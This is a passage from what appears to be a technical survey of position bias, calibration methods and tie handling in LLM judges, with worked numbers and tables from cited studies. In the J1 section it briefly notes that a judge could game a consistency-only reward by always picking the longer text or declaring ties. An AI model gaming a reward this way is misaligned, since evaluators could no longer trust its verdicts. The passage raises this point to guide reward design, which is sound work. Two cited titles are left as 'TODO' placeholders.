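*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* takes its estimate from real questions too, but cancels their content first. Its method, PriDe, assumes that a label's probability is the product of a prior, which belongs to the label, and a content term, which belongs to the text behind it. In logarithms the two add up. For a pair judged in both orders, with A always the first text:

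```
X first:   log p(A) = log prior(A) + log content(X) + k1
           log p(B) = log prior(B) + log content(Y) + k1

Y first:   log p(A) = log prior(A) + log content(Y) + k2
           log p(B) = log prior(B) + log content(X) + k2
```

The constants k1 and k2 only make the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging the two lines for A gives log prior(A) plus half of log content(X) and half of log content(Y). Averaging the lines for B gives log prior(B) plus exactly the same content. The content therefore cancels when softmax turns the averages back into probabilities, and only the prior remains:

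```
prior(i)  =  softmax of the average of log p(i) over the orders
```

In the earlier log-odds example, the judge gave A 80% with X first and 55% with Y first. The formula gives a prior of 69% for A and 31% for B. PriDe averages such priors over a small sample and divides the average out of the probabilities for all the other items, each of which needs only one call. If the judge gives A 60% on a new pair, the correction lowers it to 40%, and B wins.

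The derivation assumes that the judge's assessment of the content does not change with the order, and that the prior does not change with the arrangement of the texts. Using one average prior for every item also assumes that the preference is similar from item to item. The prior covers slot and label preferences together.

A tie option breaks the cancellation. In the prompt used by *BayesJudge*, as in most judge prompts, C still means "tied" after the texts change places. The average for C then contains the judge's real opinion about a tie, while the averages for A and B contain the mean of X and Y. If the judge rightly considers a tie unlikely, PriDe would read that as a prejudice against the letter C and correct it upward. To restore the cancellation, the tester could rotate all three answers through the letters:

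| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X is better | Y is better | Tie |
| 2 | Tie | X is better | Y is better |
| 3 | Y is better | Tie | X is better |

Each answer now appears once under each letter, so the formula applies again. This extension follows from the mathematics, but it needs to be tested on judges, because listing the tie first may also change how the judge treats a tie.

The researchers tested PriDe on 20 models and three sets of exam questions. Estimates from 2% of the questions were close to those from 20%. A prior estimated on one subject also reduced the bias on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. Most of the answers that changed were ones in which the model had low confidence. GPT-3.5 didn't provide probabilities, so the researchers sampled 100 answers per prompt, which removes much of PriDe's cost advantage on closed models.

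### CalibraEval: a correction fitted to judges

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, argued that a fixed prior is too simple for judges, because bias and content may not combine by multiplication. Their method learns a curve, g, that converts the raw probability of A into a corrected one. It needs no correct answers, only the fact that a fair judge would respond to certain changes in a predictable way. Each pair in the estimation set gets three prompts:

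| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | What a fair judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | |
| s1 | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | Gives A the same probability as in s0 |
| s2 | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | Gives A the probability B had in s0 |

The software then looks for the curve with the smallest total penalty over all the pairs:

```
penalty  =  ( g(s0) + g(s2) - 1 )^2  +  ( g(s0) - g(s1) )^2  -  0.5 ( g(s0) - g(s2) )^2
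```

The two added terms penalise verdicts that change with the labels or with the slots. The subtracted term favours curves that keep X and Y apart, because a curve that always returned 50% would incur neither penalty but be useless. The curve can take any shape as long as a higher raw probability never gives a lower corrected one.

Li and colleagues tested six judges on RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench. The table shows average agreement between the verdicts after the slots and labels changed, measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect:

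| Judge | No correction | Told to ignore order | Empty prompt | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

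Calibrating on an empty prompt made every judge less consistent, which supports the objection that "N/A" is a poor stand-in for two real texts. An instruction to avoid position bias also made five of the six judges less consistent. CalibraEval had the best average for every judge, but it optimises consistency, and the researchers fitted it on the whole test set. For GPT-3.5, fitting it on a tenth of the data still gave more than 85% of the improvement.

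Accuracy is a more independent check, and it improved less. On RewardBench, GPT-3.5 was right 65.3% of the time without correction, 66.4% with PriDe and 67.1% with CalibraEval. GPT-4o's consistency had little room to improve, and the weaker judges remained inconsistent even after the best correction.

For a two-label verdict, PriDe and CalibraEval have much the same effect, moving the cutoff for choosing A away from 50%. With a prior of 69%, PriDe chooses A only when A's raw probability is above 69%. This fixes the pair with readings of 80% and 55%, since X now wins in both orders. It can't fix a pair with readings of 95% and 80%, because both are above the cutoff. CalibraEval's more flexible curve matters mainly to evaluators who use the corrected probabilities, not just the verdicts.

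Label probabilities can also be overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared them with actual outcomes on 490 pairs. In the group where the judge gave A an average probability of 98%, A won only 61% of the time. Correcting for a constant preference would leave most of this overconfidence in place, since dividing by a 69% prior for A would lower 98% only to 96%. The average error was 0.27 for label probabilities and 0.12 when the judge stated a probability in words, so an evaluator who needs a measure of confidence should ask the judge to state one.

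### Removing a constant preference can leave the flips

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) explains why a correction can look successful while the verdicts keep flipping. A common measure of bias is how unevenly a model's answers are spread over the letters. When every option appears equally often in every position, this unevenness is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the skew, which is how unevenly the answers to the flipped questions are spread. A correction that reduces only the skew therefore lowers the measured bias without reducing the flip rate. Stable answers contribute nothing to the measure, because a text that wins in both orders wins once in each slot.

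The judge in the earlier example flipped on 25 of 100 pairs, 18 times toward the first slot and 7 toward the second. Suppose a correction evens out the direction of the flips without reducing their number:

| | Flips to first slot | Flips to second slot | Flip rate | Skew | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 | 7 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| After | 13 | 12 | 25% | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The measured bias falls by more than 90%, but the order still decides a quarter of the pairs.

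Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern in 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared corrections that divide out a prior with a method that asks each question in one order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. The figures below cover questions with at least three options. "Accuracy range" is how far accuracy moves, in percentage points, when the correct answer always sits at one letter rather than another:

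| Method | Stop flipping | Start flipping | Accuracy range | Change in accuracy | Change in questions always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 | | |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch average | 2.6% | 1.3% | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Order and reversal multiplied | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then multiplied | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe greatly narrowed the accuracy range, so it removed much of the preference for particular letters. But it stopped some questions from flipping and made nearly as many others start. The share of model pairs whose ranking depended on the order, which is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know which of two systems is better, stayed at 15.4%. Multiplying the two orders reduced it to 10.6%.

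The remaining flips seem to come from uncertainty. Questions were much more likely to flip when the two leading options had similar probabilities, and neither a constant correction nor combining the orders can identify which of two close options is right. About two in five of the flips resolved by combining the orders ended in a wrong answer, which is why the share of questions that were always wrong rose by more than accuracy did.

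The two kinds of correction also remove different preferences. When the researchers added artificial letter preferences to the logits on MMLU, PriDe largely removed every kind they tried. Multiplying the probabilities from an order by those from its reversal completely cancelled a steady preference for early letters over late ones, because each option appears once near the front and once near the back. It didn't cancel a preference for the outer letters, A and D, because reversing four options only swaps the options in those two positions. With two texts and no tie option, every constant preference cancels, and both orders always give the same combined verdict. A flip rate of zero after combining therefore follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence of accuracy.

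Some recent models may have little constant preference left to remove. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models to answer MMLU questions with one letter. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.6% of questions when the order changed and on 1.7% when the same prompt was repeated. The rates for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed (21.0%) than when the prompt was repeated (16.8%). Comparing swaps with repeats before building a correction can help show whether one is needed. Close comparisons between two texts may still reveal a preference that exam questions don't.

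### How order enters the model's computation

Correcting the probabilities does not remove the source of the preference, which lies partly in attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. If X comes before Y, the model can use X when it processes Y, but its representation of X cannot depend on Y. Swapping the texts reverses this, so the model performs a different computation on the same two texts.

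The layout of the prompt matters for the same reason. When a source article comes before two summaries, the model can take the article into account as it processes each summary. If the article comes last, the model can combine the three texts only at the tokens after the summaries. This could contribute to the changes in bias that Zarei and colleagues found when they moved the article.

Models also encode how far apart tokens are, often in a way that gives nearby tokens more weight. In a judge prompt, the second text is closer than the first to the point where the model answers. Zhao and colleagues found that nearness had a strong effect with labelled examples. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new inputs Negative. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes position bias to both causal attention,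 which generally favours distant content, and position encoding, which favours nearby content. These opposing effects may help explain why some judges favour the first position and others the second.

The method in that paper, PINE, changes both mechanisms without retraining the model. It lets the model use each text when processing the other, so neither has the advantage of coming later. It then assigns positions by how much attention each text receives rather than by the order in the prompt. The result is therefore the same whichever text the evaluator puts first. On the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, PINE improved judges' accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, and Llama 3 70B overtook GPT-4o.

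PINE is stronger than an averaged correction because it removes the effect of order on every pair, but it can't remove a preference for a letter. If X is labeled A in one prompt and B in the other, the model still receives different inputs, and a bias toward A can still decide the verdict. PINE also doesn't change the threshold for declaring a tie, so a judge that avoids ties could now name the same false winner in both orders.

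### Training a judge on both orders

Training can teach a model to give the same verdict whichever text comes first. The simplest method includes each pair in the training data in both orders, with the correct label changed to match. Always choosing A is then right exactly half the time, so training doesn't reinforce a preference for A.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can discourage position preference more strongly. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains judges that reason before answering. It places both orders of a pair in the same batch and uses a reward that the model receives only if both verdicts are correct. If the verdicts only had to agree, a judge could earn the reward by always choosing the longer text or, if ties are allowed, by always declaring a tie.

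Such training doesn't guarantee consistency on new material. The judge described earlier, which Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained to give consistent verdicts, kept its verdict on only 45.5% of JudgeBench pairs when the order changed. Improvement also depends on the measure. Ok and colleagues cite a training method by Guda and colleagues that reduced one measure of bias across reorderings but not a measure of how unevenly the answers were distributed. A developer should therefore test a trained judge by swapping the order of texts in pairs from a source not used in training, and report accuracy alongside the flip rate.

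### Training that keeps ties

One possible cause of tie avoidance is training data without ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that annotation guidelines typically rule out ties explicitly, and that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed at the time. This makes the explanation more plausible but isn't direct evidence about any judge.

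The usual mathematics of preference training leaves ties out as well. The Bradley-Terry model gives each text a score, r, and turns the difference into a probability of winning. The two probabilities add up to 1, so two equal texts each get 50%. The Rao-Kupper model adds a parameter, v, that reserves some probability for a tie:

```
P(X wins)  =  exp(r_X) / ( exp(r_X) + v exp(r_Y) )
P(Y wins)  =  exp(r_Y) / ( exp(r_Y) + v exp(r_X) )
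P(tie)     =  1 - P(X wins) - P(Y wins)
```

When v is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The paper on ties sets it to 3:

| Score of X minus score of Y | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |

A larger v acts like a higher threshold for naming a winner. Training on a pair labelled as a tie pushes the two scores together, whereas a forced label would push them apart in an arbitrary direction.

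*TODO* (2025) builds a similar three-way model into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, this version modelled preferences better than standard DPO, both on data like the training set and on other data. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) lets annotators decline to choose, and sorts the resulting ties by whether both answers are good or both are bad. Models trained on labels from small language models that could declare ties did better than models trained on forced choices from larger models or human experts.

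That is a good reason to let a judge declare ties when its verdicts will train another model, but it is weaker evidence about the judge itself. The researchers measured the quality of the models trained on the labels, and tie labels can improve training even if some of them are wrong, for example because leaving out doubtful winners reduces noise. Similarly, a model trained with TODO may represent equal preferences well and still name a winner when a prompt asks it which text is better. To show that training stops a judge from avoiding ties, a developer would have to train a judge on ties and then test its verdicts on pairs known to be equal and on pairs with small real differences.

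### Access, cost and tests with ties

The methods differ most in what the evaluator must be able to see or change:

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Tested on a judge's tie option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-prompt calibration | Label probabilities | One extra call per prompt layout, or three with three empty inputs | No; an empty pair is itself a tie |
| PriDe | Label probabilities, or many sampled answers | About 1.05 calls per pair if 5% of pairs supply the prior | No; exam questions only in the original study, two labels in later tests on judges |
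| CalibraEval | Label probabilities | Three calls for each estimation pair, one for the rest | No; two labels, and accuracy excluded pairs that people had called ties |
| PINE | Model weights and attention code | Extra computation on every call | No; each RewardBench pair has a better answer |
| Training on both orders | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and labelled pairs | A training run with two prompts per pair | J1's pairwise judge had to pick a winner |
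| Training with ties | The same, plus tied labels | A training run, and labels that include ties | No; the tests covered preference modelling and the trained models' quality |

For an evaluator who has label probabilities and uses a two-label prompt, PriDe is the correction that takes the least compute to try. The evaluator can check it by swapping the order of the texts in pairs that weren't used to estimate the prior, and reporting the flip rate separately from the direction of the flips. If the flips become balanced but no rarer, a better estimate of the prior is unlikely to help much. If the prompt includes a tie option, the evaluator should also measure ties on equal and unequal pairs before and after the correction, because every method that rescales the label probabilities can unintentionally move the tie threshold.

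## Combining the two orders into one result

Judging each pair in both orders produces two verdicts per pair, but a leaderboard or an experiment usually needs a single number. Pairs with the same winner in both orders are easy to score. The rest need a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can shift a win rate by several percentage points or change which system ranks first.

### Four rules for undecided pairs

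In the earlier example, a judge compared systems X and Y on 100 pairs. X won 40 of them in both orders and Y won 25. That leaves 35 undecided pairs: 25 flips, 6 ties in one order only and 4 ties in both. The table treats all 35 alike:

| Rule for an undecided pair | Result for X |
|---|---|
| Call it a tie | 40 wins, 25 losses, 35 ties |
| Give each system half a win | 57.5% |
| Drop it | 61.5% (40 of 65) |
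| Pick a winner at random | 57.5% on average |

The MT-Bench researchers counted a flip as a tie. This keeps wins, losses and ties separate, but anyone who wants a percentage still has to decide how to count the ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side, because the Bradley-Terry model it uses for ranking doesn't allow ties.

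*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks systems using only the pairs with a stable winner and reports the order-sensitive pairs separately. If one system wins nearly all the stable pairs against another, the Bradley-Terry strengths grow without limit, so the researchers interpret only the ranks.

A knockout tournament needs a winner for every match, so *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* picks the winner at random when the two orders give different results. In the example, random picks would add a standard deviation of about 3 points, so two evaluators could report 54% and 61% from the same verdicts. Random picks can also outvote a real preference. Suppose one of five judges consistently prefers X and the other four change their choice when the order is swapped. X would win the match if those four abstained, but it wins only 69% of the time if each votes at random.

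Half-wins and dropping are closely related:

```
half-win rate  =  50%  +  winner coverage x (win rate after dropping - 50%)
```

For X, that is 50% + 0.65 × 11.5 points, or 57.5%. The two rules always agree on which of two directly compared systems is ahead, but they can rank several systems differently when coverage varies. Suppose system P has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 undecided pairs against a baseline, while Q has 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 undecided pairs. Dropping the undecided pairs puts P ahead, 75% to 67%, while counting them as half-wins puts Q ahead, 65% to 60%.

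Dropping gives X a higher percentage but not stronger evidence of a lead. The 95% confidence interval for X is about 50% to 73% after dropping and 50% to 65% with half-wins, and both just include an even result. *What Proves You Wrong* treats each pair as one observation, rather than each verdict. Counting the example's 200 verdicts as independent would narrow the half-win interval to about 51% to 64% and make X's lead look statistically significant.

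An evaluator who judges each pair in only one order can't use any of these rules, because one order doesn't show which verdicts would flip. If the model picked whichever text came first in all 25 flipped pairs, then, leaving out the six one-order ties, X would win 65 to 25 if it always came first and lose 40 to 50 if it always came second.

### Why a flip is not a declared tie

When a judge picks a different text after the order is swapped, the evaluator combines the two opposite verdicts into a tie. This differs from a tie that the judge declares, which is a verdict that the texts are equal.

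*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* relied entirely on ties of this kind. Four small models compared passages that people had graded differently for relevance to a search query. The models had to name a winner, so they never declared a tie themselves. The researchers recorded one whenever the two orders gave contradictory verdicts, which happened on 24% to 45% of pairs. (The other figures published for the lowest case imply a rate nearer 30%.)

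The researchers interpret these ties as the model treating both passages as equally relevant. But on about three quarters of them, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, which, as explained earlier, doesn't show whether it was indifferent. All of these ties were wrong according to the human grades.

The tie rule even determines which judge looks best. These results are for the 2019 test collection, with the half-credit column calculated from the published rates:

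| Judge | Flips | Accuracy, flips as errors | Accuracy, half credit | Accuracy, flips dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 50.4% | 72.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 57.6% | 73.6% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 56.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 92.7% |

Llama ranks first if flips count as errors, Mistral if they earn half credit, and Qwen if they are excluded. Qwen rarely chose the worse passage in both orders, but it flipped more than any other judge.

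Collecting more votes resolves some ties but not others. If a judge picks at random, four votes split evenly 37.5% of the time, but 100 votes do so only 8% of the time. If it always picks the first slot, the votes split evenly however many there are, as long as each order is used equally often. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, 905 of the Qwen judge's 929 even splits at temperature 0 were of this second type, so more prompts and calls probably wouldn't resolve most of them.

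Combining the label probabilities from both orders can help where counting votes doesn't. When the same researchers tested this on 120 other items, it removed the conflict between orders and improved accuracy.

### The cost of leaving a pair undecided

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* also measured how much the tie rule affects a conclusion. Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 items and voted four times per decision, using each of two prompts with the texts in both orders. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of decisions that split evenly between the two texts rose from 19.1% to 38.8%.

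Lowering the temperature appeared to reduce accuracy by 1.9 points when even splits were left undecided, and to raise it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled them. Neither change was statistically significant, but the 9.8-point difference between the two rules was. That difference is half the increase in even splits, because a coin toss is right half the time.

A worked case from the paper shows how a stronger position effect can produce more ties even when the judge favours the right text equally often. Both judges below choose the correct text 60% of the time on average, and each casts four votes, two per order:

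| Chance of choosing the correct text | Correct decision | Undecided | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in either order | 47.5% | 34.6% | 17.9% |
| 100% in one order, 20% in the other | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% |

The order-dependent judge makes fewer correct decisions but no wrong ones. Which judge is more useful depends on what an undecided pair costs. If a wrong decision costs 1 and an undecided pair costs c, then:

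```
average cost  =  share wrong  +  c x share undecided
```

For Qwen, the lower temperature reduced the estimated average cost when c was below 0.87, but the reduction was statistically significant only when c was below 0.165. A developer should therefore leave ties undecided if a person can judge them at little expense, but a tournament that can't continue without a winner needs a way to break them.

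### A model with a slot effect and ties

Fitting a statistical model makes it possible to estimate the slot effect and the tendency to tie separately. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, did this for the advertisement comparisons described earlier. They used the Bradley-Terry model with Davidson's 1970 extension for ties and a term for presentation order from Davidson and Beaver (1977):

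```
total      =  v_A e^delta  +  v_B  +  nu sqrt(v_A v_B e^delta)

P(A wins)  =  v_A e^delta / total
P(B wins)  =  v_B / total
P(tie)     =  nu sqrt(v_A v_B e^delta) / total
```

A is the text in the first slot and B the text in the second. The strengths v_A and v_B are positive numbers, and a higher strength means more wins. In *LLMAdBench*, each of four possible places for an advertisement has a strength; on a leaderboard, each competing system would have one. The order effect, delta, is zero for a judge with no slot preference and positive for one that favours the first slot. The tie parameter, nu, is zero if ties never occur and grows as they become more common. The constant e is about 2.718.

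Suppose the texts are equally strong and delta is 0.8, the same bias as in the earlier log-odds example:

| Tie parameter (nu) | First slot wins | Tie | Second slot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 0% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 65.9% | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |

In every row, the first slot is 2.2 times as likely to win as the second. With a higher tie parameter, the judge names fewer false winners, but when it does name a winner, it favours the first slot just as strongly. Tie avoidance and position bias therefore need separate measurements.

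In this model, ties are most likely when the second text is just strong enough to cancel the first slot's advantage, rather than when the texts are equally strong. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) proposes a model in which order can affect which text wins but not whether there is a tie. This model is more natural for a judge that first decides whether the texts differ, but it is harder to fit.

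*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends using a Bradley-Terry model with an order term instead of average win rates. However, adding such a term can make the results less accurate if the judge is unbiased. In a simulation of that case, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that a model with bias terms identified 79% of the top items, compared with 86% for the ordinary model. The same paper notes that a position effect can be estimated because the order varies within a pair, so the evaluator still needs to swap the order.

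### Averaging can shrink the lead

Half-wins cancel a constant slot preference when the two texts are equal, but they still understate the judge's preference for the better text when they are unequal. Suppose X is better by 1 on the log-odds scale, so an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time. A judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time would choose X 96% of the time when X comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so X is still ahead, but by much less than with the unbiased judge.

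Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the size of this effect for texts of similar quality. A judge's sensitivity is how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality. If s is the first slot's share of wins between equal texts minus the second slot's share, then:

```
sensitivity after averaging  =  true sensitivity x (1 - s^2)    (approximately)
```

For the judge above, s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so averaging leaves 36% of its sensitivity. Most real judges lose far less. Across 15 judges, the median sensitivity after averaging was 93% of the estimate from a model with a slot term, although Llama 4 Scout's was only 54%.

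This matters most to evaluators who combine several judges and give less weight to those with low sensitivity, because they may discard a judge that recognises quality but has a strong slot preference. Leaving out the slot term when fitting individual verdicts can also change a ranking. On MT-Bench, a model without the term ranked Claude-v1 above GPT-4. Adding the term put GPT-4 ahead, in agreement with the ranking from human votes.

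The slot term also improved predictions more than a tie parameter did. It reduced log loss on new verdicts by 0.08 to 0.14 on four datasets, while adding Davidson's tie parameter to a similar model reduced it by less than 0.01. However, the test scored each tie as half a win, so predicting ties as ties rather than half-wins could do little to improve the result.

### A separate tie parameter for each pair of systems

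Davidson's model uses one tie parameter for all systems, which may be too simple. For example, two versions of the same language model might tie more often than two unrelated models of equal strength, because their answers are more alike.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that models with a single tie parameter had errors above 10% when predicting ties in Chatbot Arena. Their data covered 129 chatbots and about 1.37 million human votes, of which 20.4% were ties. They therefore gave each pair of chatbots, i and j, its own tie parameter:

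```
nu_ij   =  e^(eta_ij)
eta_ij  =  g_i · phi_j  +  g_j · phi_i
```

Here g_i is a short list of numbers that the model learns for chatbot i, and phi_i is a list fixed in advance. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With this "factored" form, the model learns fewer numbers than if it learned one for each of the 3,455 pairs that had met, and information from one pair can improve the estimate for another.

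In Davidson's model, two equally strong chatbots with no order effect have a 20% chance of a tie when the tie parameter is 0.5 and a 33% chance when it is 1. Separate tie parameters therefore let the tie rate differ between equally matched pairs, while a single parameter would give them all the same rate.

The factored model reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and also fitted wins and losses better. Factoring affected the ranking less than allowing for correlations between chatbots' performances did. The top chatbots' ranks were stable under every model tested, while lower-ranked chatbots moved more. The data were human votes, and the model has no term for presentation order, so it would need one to account for an LLM judge's position bias.

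### How tie handling changes margins and rankings

Ties reduce the measured margin, which can make an evaluation look as if it needs more data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* drops ties and gives a formula for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

```
judgments needed  =  2.63 / (win rate - 0.5)^2
```

X's 61.5% win rate after dropping pairs requires about 200 decisive pairs, or roughly 300 pairs in total at 65% coverage. Its half-win rate of 57.5% requires about 290 pairs, so dropping pairs doesn't reduce the number needed here. The formula gives about 470 for the half-win rate, which is too high because it assumes that every result is a win or a loss, and results that include half-wins vary less.

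The tie rule also affects how consistent a judge appears when it compares three systems. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* averaged each preference over both orders and counted anything from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, 21% to 23% of instructions produced a non-transitive result, compared with 2% or less without the tie range. This judge's position bias was so strong that many of its averages were close to 50%.

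Some of these results aren't real contradictions. The study counts a result as non-transitive if X ties with Y, Y ties with Z and X beats Z, but two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties cause 85% to 90% of transitivity violations.

Offering the judge a tie option had a similarly rule-dependent effect. GPT-4-Turbo reasoned in writing about 805 instructions, with and without a checklist of criteria. The table shows the number of non-transitive results:

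| Prompt | Without the tie range: no tie option | Without the tie range: tie option | With the tie range: no tie option | With the tie range: tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 92 | 153 | 144 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 52 | 139 | 177 | 193 |

The researchers conclude that allowing ties increases non-transitivity. The increase is clear without the tie range, but with it the number of non-transitive cases rose for one prompt and fell slightly for the other.

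The final ranking of 20 models was less sensitive to rounding. Its rank correlation with the human leaderboard was 85.4% when the researchers used the averaged preferences directly, 84.8% when they rounded them to wins, losses and ties, and 84.4% when they rounded nearly all of them to wins or losses. These differences are too small to favour one method.

Other design choices mattered more. When the researchers ranked the models by win rate against a single baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank across all baselines. Judging each pair in both orders also helped. With one call per pair in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. With two calls in each order, the overall win rates contained no such cycle.

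### What to report

A reader can recalculate the result under another rule only if the evaluator publishes the counts. If the leader or the ranking changes with the rule, the evaluator should report both versions. The right-hand column fills in the list for the 100-pair example, with invented settings for the readout and prompt:

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Both orders | Two separate calls per pair, with label A always on the first text |
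| Flip rate | 25 of 100 pairs: 18 toward the first slot, 7 toward the second |
| Tie rates | Ties in both orders on 4 pairs and in one order on 6, or 7% of verdicts |
| Coverage | Same winner in both orders on 65 pairs (X 40, Y 25); no pairs without a usable verdict |
| Readout | Most likely first token at temperature 0; compliance rate 98% |
| Exact prompt ending | "I will choose Option" at the start of the model's reply, with no space after it |
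| Tie rule | Half a win each for all 35 undecided pairs: X 57.5%; X 61.5% if they are dropped |
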